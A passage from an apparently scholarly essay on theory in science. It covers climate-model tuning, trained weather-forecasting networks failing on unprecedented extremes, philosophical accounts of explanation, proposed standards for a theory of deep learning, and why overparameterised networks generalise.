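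$$\Delta T \approx \frac{F}{\kappa + \lambda}$$

$F$ is the energy imbalance that humans and nature have imposed, $\kappa$ is the heat that the deep ocean takes up per degree of warming, and $\lambda$ is the extra energy that the planet sheds to space per degree. Suppose two models both have a $\kappa$ of 0.8. In the first, $\lambda$ is 1.6 and $F$ is 2.1. In the second, $\lambda$ is 0.8 and $F$ is lower, at 1.4, because its polluting particles reflect more sunlight. Both warm by about 0.9 °C. But in the long run the ocean stops taking up heat, and a doubling of carbon dioxide, which adds about 3.7 watts per square metre, warms the first model by 2.3 °C and the second by 4.6 °C. We therefore can't choose between their forecasts by checking how well they match past warming.

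In 2007, Jeffrey Kiehl found this kind of pattern in real models. Those more sensitive to carbon dioxide also tended to have a weaker total $F$, so their simulated past warming varied less between models than one would expect. Some centres may have unintentionally tuned their models to past warming, though the pattern was less clear in the next generation and has other possible explanations.

### A model that warmed too much

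*Tuning the MPI‐ESM1.2 Global Climate Model* (Mauritsen and Roeckner, 2020) describes how a team at the Max Planck Institute for Meteorology in Hamburg deliberately tuned its model's climate sensitivity, the long-run warming from doubled carbon dioxide. The team had found programming errors in the model's atmosphere, some of which broke the conservation of energy. Correcting them roughly doubled the sensitivity, from 3.5 °C to about 7 °C. In the corrected model, low tropical clouds dissolved quickly as the surface warmed and let in more sunlight. The old version had already warmed more than the real Earth over the twentieth century, so the team decided to bring the sensitivity down to about 3 °C.

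Measuring the sensitivity of the full model takes weeks or months of computing. The team instead ran the atmosphere alone for about ten simulated years, once with normal sea temperatures and once with the sea 4 °C warmer, and both runs finished overnight. The difference in radiation between them gives an estimate of $\lambda$, and halving $\lambda$ roughly doubles the sensitivity.

The most effective constant was the rate at which shallow clouds mix with the air around them. In an early test, the team raised it tenfold. More mixing left moisture higher up, so in a warmer climate cloud decreased near the surface but increased above it. Later changes pushed the sensitivity back up to 4.8 °C, and the team had to find other constants to bring it down again. Changing some of these made the Arctic sea ice too thin or tropical land too dry. One constant controlled the rain over tropical land, though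 Mauritsen and Roeckner write that they don't know how. The final sensitivity was 2.8 °C.

A set of 100 simulations with the tuned atmosphere follows the observed warming closely. This confirms that the tuning worked, but it isn't an independent test of the model. The team also used a much simpler model to test the effect of keeping the sensitivity at 7 °C and strengthening the cooling from particles instead. The total warming was about right, but the decades from the 1960s to the early 2000s were too cold. So the course of the warming over time rules out some combinations of sensitivity and particle cooling that would fit the total.

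Other centres built models with very different sensitivities. In the models that informed the IPCC's 2013 report, sensitivity ranged from 2.1 to 4.7 °C. After four decades of model development, the range widened to 1.8 to 5.6 °C in the next generation, which informed the 2021 report. Balaji and colleagues point out that many of these newer models fall outside the range the IPCC considers very likely. Mauritsen and Roeckner cite evidence that the higher values came from a change many centres made in how their models represent clouds outside the tropics.

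### Tinkering and its defenders

In 2005, Held described climate model development as "engineering, or even tinkering", though he said he meant no insult. Some parts of a model don't need tinkering. For example, developers can check the code for radiation in clear skies against far more detailed calculations, which rest on laboratory measurements. But developers did not then agree on the best scheme for rising moist air, and they tried out ideas based on experience and personal taste. Held thought improvements often came from luck rather than systematic analysis.

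Hourdin and colleagues describe a problem with tinkering in climate models that Rahimi and Recht would recognise from neural network architectures adapted to one training method. When a developer replaces a poor scheme with a more realistic one, the simulation often gets worse, because the other constants had been compensating for the old scheme's errors. The more heavily a centre has tuned its model, the harder it becomes to show that a real improvement in a scheme makes the model better.

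Balaji and colleagues nevertheless defend tuning as "far from being a weakness of models". Developers learn how the parts of a climate affect one another largely by adjusting them and watching what happens, and no foreseeable computer will make the adjustments unnecessary. They also recommend history matching, which discards every combination of constants that clearly conflicts with observations or detailed simulations and keeps the rest. If nothing is left, the scheme itself must be wrong, so history matching can refute a scheme, whereas a search for the best fit always returns some answer. Balaji and colleagues admit that two errors could still cancel out.

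The comparison between tuning a climate model and choosing hyperparameters for a neural network is fair up to a point. But developers of the Hamburg model mostly adjust about eight constants for clouds, each of which describes a physical process and has a limited range of plausible values. Training a large network adjusts billions of weights, and nobody assigns them meanings in advance. The constants in a climate model also sit inside equations with known conservation laws. Those laws gave the Hamburg team a reason to correct their errors even though the corrected model would match past warming less well. An engineer who changes an ordinary network and sees its loss rise has no comparable law to justify keeping the change.

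Some climate scientists think their fields are losing this advantage. In *The Relevance of Theory for Contemporary Research in Atmospheres, Oceans, and Climate*, the MIT meteorologist Kerry Emanuel (2020) complained that large data sets and complicated code take up more and more of researchers' time. He was writing about simulations that include physics, but he still asked for a better balance between models, observations and theory. Bjorn Stevens (2020), who edited the essay, described the danger as a generation of researchers who use enormous computers ineffectively and miss the new ideas that lead to breakthroughs. According to the blogger DTLR (2020), Emanuel sees the same shift in teaching, where computational methods have displaced physics.

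### Forecasts from trained networks

A weather network learns from a reanalysis, a reconstruction of past weather that combines observations with a physics-based model. Most networks train on ERA5, the reanalysis of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, using data from 1979 onwards. The network receives the state of the global atmosphere at one moment and predicts the state six or twelve hours later. To forecast further ahead, it takes its own output as the next input, so a ten-day forecast may need forty steps. Once trained, such networks run 10,000 to 100,000 times faster than physics-based models, according to *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* (Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues, 2025).

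These forecasting networks have no built-in equations for the Coriolis effect or the conservation of energy. They still depend on physics indirectly, because they are trained on reanalysis data, which uses physical equations to fill the gaps between observations.

Neural networks forecast weather very well. In *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026) compared three networks with the European centre's high-resolution physics-based model on the weather of 2020. Across all conditions, two of the three predicted temperatures over land better than the physics-based model at most lead times, and all three predicted wind speeds better at nearly all lead times. The European centre has run its own network, AIFS, alongside its physics-based system since February 2025. *Predicting regional gray swans via translocation* (October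 2026) counts AIFS among the systems that consistently match or surpass physics-based forecasts on common measures.

Newer networks produce many alternative forecasts to show how uncertain the outcome is, as physics-based systems have long done. In *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026) tested two of these networks, FGN and GenCast, against the European centre's set of about 50 physics-based forecasts for the tropical cyclones of 2025. They turned each system's predicted storm positions into a probability map and looked up the value at the storm's actual position. FGN gave that position a higher value than the physics-based system did for about 90% of the 41 storms they could compare, and GenCast did so for 78%.

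However, both networks underestimated the strongest winds, while the physics-based system stayed within 10% of the reference. The training data may partly explain this, since cyclones are too weak in ERA5 itself. *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI*, from August 2026, supports this explanation. It introduces WeatherNext Cyclones, a network that was also trained on a worldwide database of historical cyclones. For storms from 2023 to 2025, its forecasts of track, intensity and size were on average as good as those leading operational models made with at least a day less lead time. It did this with far coarser inputs than those of the regional models that specialise in intensity.

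Accurate prediction, then, doesn't require an explicit theory. The networks may have learned physical relationships that nobody gave them. Cyclones with stronger winds have lower central pressure, and Chalumeau and colleagues found that the networks reproduce this relationship, apart from a general bias towards weak storms. FGN does so even though its training scored wind and pressure separately. But a meteorologist can't read the relationship from the weights as they could from an equation, so it is hard to know in advance where it will stop holding.

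### Weather that the training data lack

Zhang and colleagues also tested the networks on record-breaking weather. They took every case in 2020 where the temperature or wind at some place broke the record for that calendar month in the data for 1979–2017. They found 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records, although one heatwave can account for many neighbouring records. On these cases the ranking reversed, and the physics-based model did better at almost every forecast range. The networks' forecasts were too cool for heat records and too warm for cold records. Their errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which the weather beat the old record, as if the forecasts for each place had a soft limit near the most extreme value in the training data.

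Choosing cases by what happened can favour a system that predicts extremes too often. Zhang and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison on cases in which the forecast exceeded the record, with the same result. A more serious limitation is that the networks they tested produce a single forecast and typically learn by minimising squared error, which rewards predictions close to the average. Zhang and colleagues expect newer networks to have similar trouble but did not test them. Chalumeau and colleagues' results are more encouraging, since the advantage of FGN and GenCast over the physics-based system was larger near cyclones than over the globe as a whole, although a strong cyclone may resemble some in the training data.

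Sun and colleagues removed that doubt by controlling the training data. They trained FourCastNet on the weather of 1979–2015 after deleting every moment at which the air pressure anywhere in the tropics fell below 988 hectopascals. Lower pressure means a stronger storm, so this removed nearly all cyclones of Category 3 and above. Because it also removed a quarter of the data, they trained a control network on an equally small set that kept the strong storms. They trained five copies of each version and tested them on 20 Category 5 storms from 2018 to 2023, whose pressure fell below 970 hectopascals.

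The control network did about as well as one trained on all the data. The network trained without strong storms predicted that storms would strengthen at first, then nearly stop strengthening once their pressure approached 988 hectopascals, and its forecasts barely went below 980. When Sun and colleagues started it from a storm already stronger than that, it predicted that the storm would weaken. For Hurricane Lee in 2023, whose winds rose by 140 kilometres per hour in a day, it predicted a moderate storm and gave no sign that anything was wrong. Yet this network did as well as the others on everyday global weather and on the paths of the storms, so the usual scores would not have revealed the problem.

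The training data still contained plenty of low pressures, in storms outside the tropics, but these didn't help, probably because such storms work differently. Tropical cyclones draw their energy from condensing water vapour, while storms further from the equator grow by the mechanism that Charney and Eady described. When Sun and colleagues removed strong cyclones from only one ocean basin, the network predicted storms there much better, and for 3 of 13 storms in the western Pacific it matched the network trained on everything, so what the network learned in one ocean partly carried over to another. Zhang and colleagues mention a network that predicted Dubai's unprecedented rainfall of 2024 well, perhaps because it had learned from similar events elsewhere.

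Sun and colleagues also checked whether the forecasts obeyed a basic physical balance. Near the centre of a cyclone, the pressure difference has to balance the Coriolis effect, as in the open ocean, and also keep the air on its tightly curved path:

$$g\,\frac{\partial Z}{\partial r} = \frac{V^2}{r} + fV$$

$V$ is the wind speed around the centre, $r$ the distance from it, $g$ the acceleration due to gravity and $Z$ the height of a surface of constant pressure. For a wind of 50 metres per second 50 kilometres from the centre, at 20 degrees north, the first term on the right is about 20 times the second. The reanalysis data satisfy this balance. Both the network trained on everything and the one trained without strong storms produced forecasts that violated it within about 200 kilometres of the centre, so the violation can't explain on its own why only one of them failed. But it shows that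 a forecast can be fairly accurate without satisfying this physical balance.

Sun and colleagues tested one network design on one kind of weather, and they only presume that the result applies to others. But together with the evidence from the record-breaking weather of 2020, it suggests that theory is most useful when conditions fall outside the range of past data. Newton's laws apply to storms stronger than any on record as well as to weak ones, so a model built on them need not be limited to that range.

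The subgrid schemes in the same model lack that guarantee. Luo, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *AI for atmosphere–ocean sciences*, note that the biases these schemes cause get worse in simulations of extreme events. A warmer climate also takes the schemes beyond the conditions modellers tuned them for.

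## What would count as a theory of learning systems

Accurate forecasts and governing equations are not enough to make a theory. Neural networks can forecast the weather accurately without anyone knowing quite how, and deep learning has had governing equations from the start. Philosophers of science have argued since the 1940s about what else an explanation needs, and their main answers would set rather different requirements for a theory of neural networks.

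### Four accounts of explanation

The modern debate began with Carl Hempel, who held that we explain something by deriving it from laws of nature. The premises must be true, and the derivation must depend on at least one law. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *20th Century Theories of Scientific Explanation* gives the position of Mars as an example. We can calculate where Mars will be at a future time from Newton's laws, the masses of Mars and the Sun, and their present positions and velocities. For Hempel, this calculation explains the planet's later position because it shows the position was to be expected.

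If we count the update rule as a law, deep learning already meets Hempel's standard, because the rule determines every step of training and the trained network's arithmetic determines every output. Jeffares and van der Schaar (2025), in *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable*, point out that this is in a sense a perfect explanation of anything a network does, but they think it is weak because it provides no general principles for building better networks.

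Philosophers found other problems with Hempel's account. When the Sun is 45 degrees above the horizon, a 10-metre flagpole casts a 10-metre shadow, and the pole's height explains the shadow's length. But we can also derive the pole's height from the shadow's length, which doesn't explain it. Similarly, no man who takes birth control pills becomes pregnant, so we can derive that a particular man who takes them won't, but the pills aren't the reason. Both derivations are sound, so an explanation must need more than a sound derivation.

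Michael Friedman and Philip Kitcher thought the missing element was unification. In Kitcher's version, a derivation explains a fact if it follows a pattern of argument that also works for many other facts, so that a few patterns account for many facts. Newton's account of gravity is the standard example. A stone near the ground accelerates at 9.8 metres per second squared. The Moon is about 60 times as far from the Earth's centre, so if gravity weakens with the square of the distance, the Moon's acceleration should be 3,600 times smaller, or 0.0027 metres per second squared. The size and period of its orbit give the same figure.

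To meet Kitcher's standard, a theory of networks would have to explain image classifiers, language models and weather-forecasting networks with the same few arguments. Unrelated explanations of batch normalisation and gated layers would contribute little to such a theory, even if both were correct.

James Woodward proposed in 2003 that an explanation should answer what he called "what-if-things-had-been-different questions". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation* (2023) illustrates this with the electric field around a long, straight, charged wire:

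$$E = \frac{\lambda}{2\pi\epsilon_0 r}$$

Here $E$ is the strength of the field, $\lambda$ the charge per metre of wire, $r$ the distance from the wire and $\epsilon_0$ a constant of nature. Doubling the charge doubles the field, and doubling the distance halves it. The law behind the formula also gives the field if someone bends the wire into a loop. Painting the wire does not change the field, so its colour is not part of the explanation. The flagpole is no longer a problem either, because making the pole taller would lengthen its shadow, but lengthening the shadow in another way, such as waiting for evening, would not change the pole's height.

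Woodward's questions concern interventions, which are changes to one factor that affect the outcome only through that factor. An explanation may answer them correctly over a wide or narrow range. Hooke's law, that a spring pulls back in proportion to how far it is stretched, fails when the spring is stretched too far. Newton's law of gravity holds over a much wider range but also fails where the effects of general relativity become large.

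Deep learning suits Woodward's account unusually well because researchers can change one ingredient and retrain the network, as Santurkar and colleagues did in their noise experiment on batch normalisation.

Robert Batterman drew attention to explanations that work by showing which details don't matter. A magnet loses its magnetism at a critical temperature, and a liquid and its vapour become indistinguishable at another. Magnets and fluids have little in common at the level of atoms. Yet close to those temperatures, the magnetism of certain magnets and the difference in density between liquid and vapour both roughly halve each time the gap to the critical temperature becomes eight times smaller. Physicists explain this similarity with the renormalisation group, a method of viewing a system at coarser and coarser scales and tracking which properties still make a difference. Only a few do,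 including the system's symmetry and its number of dimensions.

Philosophers disagree about how much detail an explanation should include. Carl Craver criticised a 1952 model of the nerve impulse as a sketch, because it included the opening and closing of channels in the cell membrane but not the molecular machinery that opens and closes them. Batterman and others reply that leaving detail out can improve an explanation. Michael Strevens adds that a deliberately false simplification can be informative, because it shows which factors make no difference. Stommel's rectangular ocean is an example, since the argument for a western current doesn't depend on the shape of the coast.

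Researchers who trace individual computations inside a trained network are closer to Craver's ideal, while theorists who treat a network as infinitely wide are closer to Batterman's. An explanation of Batterman's kind would identify which of a network's many design choices we can safely ignore. But it would have to show that those choices make no difference, and a simplification that only makes the algebra easier doesn't show that.

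### The seven requirements of learning mechanics

Simon and colleagues set out seven requirements for learning mechanics, based on what the established branches of mechanics in physics have achieved:

1. *Fundamental*: it starts from a basic description of how networks train. Theorists may assume things about the weights or the course of training along the way, but should eventually derive those assumptions too.
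2. *Mathematical*: it makes unambiguous statements about quantities.
3. *Predictive*: simple, repeatable measurements support its claims.
4. *Comprehensive*: it covers the training process, the network's internal activity and the final weights in one picture.
5. *Intuitive*: it makes deep learning less mysterious and prefers simple insight to technical complexity.
6. *Useful*: it greatly reduces the need to tune hyperparameters, helps people design datasets, and gives work on AI safety a firmer basis.
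7. *Humble*: it is explicit about where it stops working.

The theory they call comprehensive would not be complete. They compare a theory of everything in a network to a map as large as the world, which would be of little use. They also expect learning mechanics to fail for many small or handcrafted networks, and accept this in exchange for a simple theory of the larger ones. Learning mechanics may therefore be of little help with the tiny networks in ARC's *AlgZoo* collection, even though those look easiest to understand completely.

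The list combines several of the philosophers' ideas. Requiring first principles is close to Hempel's view, and allowing a theory to omit detail is close to Batterman's. The list doesn't explicitly include Woodward's questions about interventions, but a theory could hardly reduce tuning without answering some of them.

### Averages instead of guarantees

In much of the older theory of machine learning, researchers sought worst-case guarantees, such as an upper limit on a method's error that holds for any data. Simon and colleagues instead want accurate predictions of what typically happens. They also want to predict coarse quantities, such as the average loss over many examples, rather than the value of each weight.

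One reason is that real networks do much better than the guarantees. The no-free-lunch theorem shows that no method can learn from completely arbitrary data. If someone labels a million pictures "yes" or "no" by tossing a coin, the labels a network has seen don't help it predict the rest, so it will be right about half the time, as will any other method. Networks succeed on photographs and text because these are far from arbitrary. A guarantee that has to hold for every possible dataset can't depend on whatever makes real data learnable, so it tends to be far too pessimistic.

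The other reason is size. Following hundreds of billions of interacting weights one by one is hopeless, but physicists can't follow every molecule in a gas either, and they can still predict its pressure with the ideal gas law. Simon and colleagues also compare hyperparameters to the settings of a physical system, such as water flowing through a pipe. The Reynolds number is the water's density times its speed times the pipe's width, divided by the water's viscosity. For water moving at 1 metre per second through a pipe 2 centimetres wide, it is about 20,000. Flow in pipes usually becomes turbulent above a few thousand, so an engineer can predict that this flow will be turbulent, even though nobody can calculate the path of each swirl.

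Networks may not have many quantities like this. Simon and colleagues admit that most large-scale averages follow no simple law, or appear to follow none until someone plots them against the right quantity. A large part of the work is finding the averages that do follow a simple law.

Choosing averages also has a drawback, because a network that makes a disastrous mistake once in a million cases can still have an excellent average loss. People who worry about disasters would much rather have a guarantee. Nguyen makes the related point that alignment, the effort to make AI systems act on the values their designers intend, is also about what a system must not do, while capabilities research is about what it can do. A theory of averages might therefore satisfy an engineer who wants a lower loss but be of little help to someone who has to decide whether a system is safe.

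### Rival standards

Jeffares and van der Schaar have a more practical standard. They are concerned with odd phenomena that attract a lot of research but seldom matter in practice. In grokking, for example, a network gets all its training examples right early but does badly on new ones, then suddenly does well on those too after much more training. Researchers have mostly seen this on small algorithmic tasks, and attempts to find it in realistic settings have so far failed. Yet 149 of the main papers at NeurIPS 2024 mentioned grokking or one of two similarly popular puzzles.

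In their view, explaining grokking alone may be worth no more than solving a puzzle. An explanation becomes valuable if it improves our understanding of networks in general. They give the example of double descent, in which a network's error on new data falls, rises and then falls again as the network gets larger. Double descent was worth studying because it challenged a general rule that practitioners relied on, that once a model is too large for its data, enlarging it further only makes it worse.

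Jeffares and van der Schaar use a parody to illustrate the kind of explanation they object to. They rounded a network's weights, counted how many were prime numbers, and showed that the count follows the network's performance on new data in examples of both grokking and double descent. One could invent a theory about hidden arithmetic symmetries to explain the match. They dismiss the theory because they fitted it to results they already had, and it is very unlikely to predict anything else.

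Woodward's account gives a quicker reason to reject it. In a network that replaces negative values with zero, we can double every weight and bias that feeds into a layer and halve the weights that lead out of it. The network's outputs stay the same, but the number of primes generally changes. So the number of primes can't be what makes the network perform well.

Usefulness is a risky standard, because people often can't tell in advance what will be useful. Jeffares and van der Schaar accept that estimates of usefulness are noisy, but argue that they are still better than chance. Held also made a case for studying unimportant systems when he compared simple climate models to bacteria and fruit flies. Nobody studied fruit flies for their practical importance. Jeffares and van der Schaar partly agree, since they want researchers to keep using these phenomena as test cases for broader theories,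 but they would probably object to research that explained only the test case.

Nguyen's July 2026 paper on rigour distinguishes clear concepts, scientific understanding and reliable performance. His criteria for scientific understanding are reproducibility, prediction and explanation. Reproducibility can mean that someone else who implements the same method gets similar numbers, or that the conclusion survives a change in the experiment. The second kind matters more for a theory, and deep learning results often lack it. For instance, rankings of methods tend to change when researchers broaden the comparison.

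Nguyen also describes two difficulties particular to explaining networks. People in older sciences usually know whether a question is about atoms or cells, but with a network they often can't tell whether a behaviour comes from single units, interactions between layers, the course of training or the data. Several explanations may then fit the same behaviour, and many are proposed only after it has been observed. He also leaves open whether a trained network's computations have any description short enough for a person to understand. If they don't, a theory could still predict the results of training, but it could not explain how a particular network reaches its answers.

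*Quick paper review*, a 2026 post on LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers write, responds to Simon and colleagues directly. It objects that learning mechanics has mostly derived facts that experiments had already established, and that engineers have found few uses for it. *Maybe I was too harsh on deep learning theory (three days ago)*, a follow-up by the same writer, withdraws some of the criticism after finding parts of the work on very wide and very deep networks more interesting than expected. Some sceptics want a new central idea, comparable to relativity or quantum mechanics, that sets the present theory apart from its failed predecessors. Without one, they would need to see surprising experimental results.

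A central idea would be welcome but is hard to use as a test, because people may not recognise one when they see it. *Thoughts on learning mechanics*, by a researcher in the field, notes that Lorentz and Poincaré had already worked out much of the mathematics of special relativity, and that Einstein added the right interpretation.

The same essay suggests a more concrete test, which is to calculate a network's scaling exponent without first measuring it. Researchers have found that a network's loss falls in a regular way as its size, its data or the computation spent on it grows, and the scaling exponent measures how fast. Because the exponent depends on the data, the architecture and the training method together, a theorist who could calculate it would probably have the right concepts. Simon and colleagues likewise call this calculation a decisive test for theories of scaling.

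### Six tests

The philosophers, theorists and critics agree on enough to give six tests for any proposed piece of theory:

1. *Derivation from a stated description.* The result follows from an explicit description of the architecture, data, task and learning rule, which may be idealised as long as the simplifications are stated. A formula fitted to measurements does not pass, however accurate it is.
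2. *Prediction before measurement.* Someone states the result before anyone has measured it. Accounting for a known fact is worth less, because many accounts can usually be made to fit. Running the training and reading off the result does not count.
3. *Correct answers about interventions.* The theory gives the effect of changing one ingredient, and experiments agree.
4. *A stated range of validity.* The theory includes a way to tell where it will stop working, ideally a number that people can calculate beforehand.
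5. *Scope across systems.* The same account works for different architectures, datasets and tasks, without a new adjustment for each.
6. *Use in place of trial and error.* People can calculate a choice that they would otherwise have to search for.

Two of the seven requirements, intuitiveness and comprehensiveness, have no corresponding test here. People disagree about what is intuitive, and no experiment can settle the disagreement. Comprehensiveness is a property of a whole theory, while the tests here apply to single results.

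A result can be valuable without passing every test. Sailors used tide tables for centuries before Newton explained the tides. The tables predicted the tides well and saved a lot of trial and error, but nobody had derived them from underlying principles, and a table for London was useless in Lisbon.

The theory of the wind-driven ocean gyre shows how the tests work on a respected piece of science:

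| Test | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Derivation from a stated description | Mostly passes | The wind, the Earth's rotation and the equations of motion give the size of the flow and put the return current in the west. Stommel did not derive the friction, so the current's width is less secure. |
| Prediction before measurement | Partly passes | Sailors knew the Gulf Stream long before anyone explained it. But Stommel and Arons predicted a deep western current before floats found one. |
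| Correct answers about interventions | Passes in simulations | The western current vanished when Ferreira made the Coriolis effect the same at every latitude, and tilting the sea floor changed the gyre's strength as predicted. Nobody can try this on the real ocean. |
| A stated range of validity | Passes | The Rossby number shows that the simple balance of forces is good in the open ocean and poor in the Gulf Stream. |
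| Scope across systems | Passes | The same argument covers the strong western currents of the Atlantic, Pacific and Indian Oceans. |
| Use in place of trial and error | Partly passes | The theory told oceanographers where to look for the deep current. To describe real currents in detail, they rely on simulations, which still need tuning. |

Even a textbook success passes some of the tests only in part, so it would be unfair to expect a theory of deep learning to pass them all in full. But we can ask for more on interventions, at least for networks small enough to train repeatedly.

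### What a theory has to explain

A general theory would need to do well on these tests for several questions. The most basic is why training reaches a low loss at all. Gradient descent makes small changes to the weights that lower the loss. If there are many points where every small change raises the loss, it should get stuck at one where the loss is well above the lowest possible, as it does in simple examples. Large networks mostly avoid this. A common suggestion is that having so many weights makes the problem easier, perhaps because some small change nearly always still lowers the loss, but a theory would have to show when that is true.

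A theory would also have to explain generalisation. A network with more weights than training examples can usually fit those examples in countless ways, many of which would be useless on anything new. Training somehow tends to find ones that work on new examples. Many researchers believe that it favours simple functions, but according to Simon and colleagues, nobody has made this precise except in very special cases. It isn't even clear whether "simple" should mean, for example, having small weights or being computable by a short program. Generalisation must also depend on the data, and there is still no satisfactory theory of what photographs and text have in common that makes them learnable.

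Another question is which features and computations a network learns. A feature is a property of the input, such as an edge in a picture, that the network represents in its internal activity. Researchers have no agreed formal definition of a feature, but they do agree that a network hasn't learned any if its internal activity for a given input hardly changes during training. They also need a way to decide whether two networks have learned the same thing, because existing measures of similarity can give conflicting results.

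People can measure and extrapolate how performance depends on scale, but they can't yet derive the scaling exponents for realistic networks. A theory should give those exponents and explain why the loss falls so regularly.

A theory should also explain why some architectures and optimisers (particular versions of the training rule) work better than others. When engineers train large language models, Adam, which adapts the step size for each weight separately, consistently does better than plain gradient descent, and so does a newer optimiser called Muon. Simon and colleagues say the reasons remain fundamentally unclear. Ideally, a theory would also predict when these methods will fail and help people design better ones. Lyu and colleagues' account of gated layers is a start towards such a theory for architectures.

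The last question is how a network behaves on inputs unlike its training data. Nguyen points out that there is no reliable general way even to identify such inputs. He cites image classifiers that recognise cows much more readily on grass than on a beach, presumably because they had learned to rely on the grass. Changes to a picture that are too small for people to see can also make a network confidently misclassify it. Averages over familiar data would be a poor guide to behaviour on unfamiliar inputs, as they were for the weather network trained without strong cyclones. None of Simon and colleagues' ten open questions is specifically about such inputs.

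## Why trained networks work on new data

Since the 1970s, learning theorists have tried to use worst-case guarantees to explain success on new data. Under these guarantees, a method that chooses from a limited set of functions is unlikely to have a much higher error on new data than on its training data. For neural networks, the guarantees turned out to be too loose to be informative, and researchers have argued for a decade over what should replace them.

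### What the classical guarantees promised

A trained classifier is a function that turns an input, such as a picture, into a label. Its training error is the share of training examples it gets wrong, and its test error is the share of new examples it gets wrong. The theory assumes that the training examples and the new examples are independent draws from the same source.

For a single function chosen in advance, the training examples work like an opinion poll. The chance that its error on $n$ examples falls short of its true error by more than $\epsilon$ is at most $e^{-2n\epsilon^2}$. With 50,000 examples and a margin of one percentage point, that is about 1 in 22,000. But training chooses the function after seeing the examples, so it may pick one that does well on them by luck. If it chooses from a class $H$ of $|H|$ functions, the chance that at least one of them is misleading can be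 $|H|$ times as large. Setting this chance to a small number $\delta$ and solving for the margin gives a bound that holds with probability at least $1-\delta$:

$$\text{test error} \le \text{training error} + \sqrt{\frac{\ln|H| + \ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}$$

With 1,000 functions to choose from, 50,000 examples and a $\delta$ of 5%, the last term is 0.01, so the training error is a good guide to the test error.

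Training a network means choosing from many more functions. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016), Zhang, Bengio and colleagues trained an image classifier with 1,649,402 weights on the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10. With 32 bits per weight, there are about $2^{52.8\text{ million}}$ possible settings, which makes the last term of the bound about 19. No error rate can exceed 1, so the bound rules nothing out. Bringing the term down to 0.1 would take 1.8 billion images.

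Theorists have better measures of how rich a class is than the number of settings. The best known is the VC dimension, the size of the largest set of examples that the class can label in every possible way. It can differ greatly from the number of weights. For example, the curves $\sin(\alpha x)$ have one adjustable number and an infinite VC dimension (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026, *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*). But the VC dimension doesn't make the guarantee useful for networks. According to Dziugaite and Roy (2017), in *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks*, a network's VC dimension is typically at least the number of its weights, so a bound of this kind needs at least as many examples as weights.

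### Random labels

Gradient descent might still reach only a small part of the class, and a bound for that part might be useful. Zhang and colleagues tested this by replacing every label in CIFAR-10 with one of the ten labels chosen at random, which leaves no relationship between images and labels to learn. They kept the network and hyperparameters the same.

The network got 100% of the training images right with either true or random labels, but its accuracy on the test images fell from 85.75% with true labels to 9.78% with random ones, no better than guessing. Training on random labels took only a little longer. The networks could also fit images made of pure noise. On ImageNet, which has more than a million training images in 1,000 categories, a larger network learned 95.2% of the random labels without having its settings adjusted for the task.

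The two CIFAR-10 runs shared an architecture, a training method and a set of images, yet the network trained on the true labels worked on new pictures and the one trained on random labels didn't. An explanation based only on what the runs shared can't account for this difference. That rules out the VC dimension and similar measures. It also rules out uniform stability, a measure of how much the result of training can change when one example is swapped, because it takes no account of the labels. The explanation also can't be that training reaches only a small class of functions, since, as Sterkenburg and colleagues point out, it would then have failed to fit the random labels.

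Another candidate explanation was regularisation, techniques that discourage overfitting, such as penalising large weights or training on randomly cropped copies of the images. The network's test accuracy was 85.75% without these two techniques and 89.05% with both, so they helped, but most of its success didn't depend on them.

The remaining explanations involve the data or the particular solution that training finds. In a further experiment, Zhang and colleagues randomised only some of the labels. The network still fitted all of them, and its test error rose steadily with the share of random labels. It had evidently learned the real pattern while memorising the exceptions.

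None of this contradicts the classical theorems. A guarantee that covers every possible source of data requires a small class, but a method without that guarantee can still work well on a particular source, such as photographs.

### How a perfect fit can be harmless

Statisticians used to treat a perfect fit to noisy data as a warning. As a model grows, it captures more of the pattern but then starts to fit the noise, so its test error should fall and then rise. In double descent, the error peaks when the model is just about large enough to fit all the training data, then falls again, sometimes below its earlier minimum. Mikhail Belkin and colleagues made this curve famous in 2019, but *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (Wilson, 2025) traces it back to at least 1989.

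Even in linear regression, gradient descent favors some perfect fits over others. Suppose we have 100 examples and predict each label as a weighted sum of $d$ input numbers. If $d$ is greater than 100, infinitely many settings of the weights fit perfectly. Gradient descent that starts with all weights at zero finds the one with the smallest sum of squared weights. This is because each step only adds multiples of the training inputs to the weights, so the weights never move in a direction that has no effect on the predictions for those examples.

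If the inputs are independent random numbers from a bell curve with variance 1, and the labels contain noise of variance 1, there is an exact formula for how much that noise adds to the average squared test error. For $n$ examples it is $d/(n-d-1)$ below the peak and $n/(d-n-1)$ above it. With 100 examples:

| Number of weights | 10 | 50 | 90 | 110 | 200 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error added by noise | 0.11 | 1.02 | 10 | 11.1 | 1.01 | 0.11 |

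A model with very close to 100 weights has few ways to fit the noise, and those fits often need very large weights. There are many more ways to fit it with 1,000 weights, and the fit with the shortest weight vector spreads the effect of the noise thinly across them.

But the shortest fit also spreads the real pattern thinly across the inputs. With 1,000 equally strong inputs and 100 examples, it captures only about a tenth of the pattern. A perfect fit is harmless only if the useful inputs are much stronger than the rest.

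For example, let each example have one strong input $x$, equal to 1 or −1, and 10,000 weak random inputs whose squares add up to about 1. The label is $2x$ plus noise of 1 or −1. The weak inputs of different examples hardly overlap, so the weak weights can correct the error on each example separately, at a cost equal to the square of that error. If $w$ is the weight on the strong input, the shortest perfect fit therefore approximately minimises:

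$$w^2 + \sum_{i=1}^{100} (y_i - w x_i)^2$$

This is ridge regression, a standard way to avoid overfitting, applied to the strong input alone. It gives a $w$ of about 1.98, give or take 0.1. The weak weights fit all the noise in the training labels, but they contribute only about 0.1 to the prediction on a new example, because its weak inputs barely overlap with those in the training data. The model fits 100 noisy labels exactly, yet its prediction on a new example is typically within about 0.14 of the correct $2x$. Sterkenburg and colleagues report that statisticians call such a function "simple-plus-spiky".

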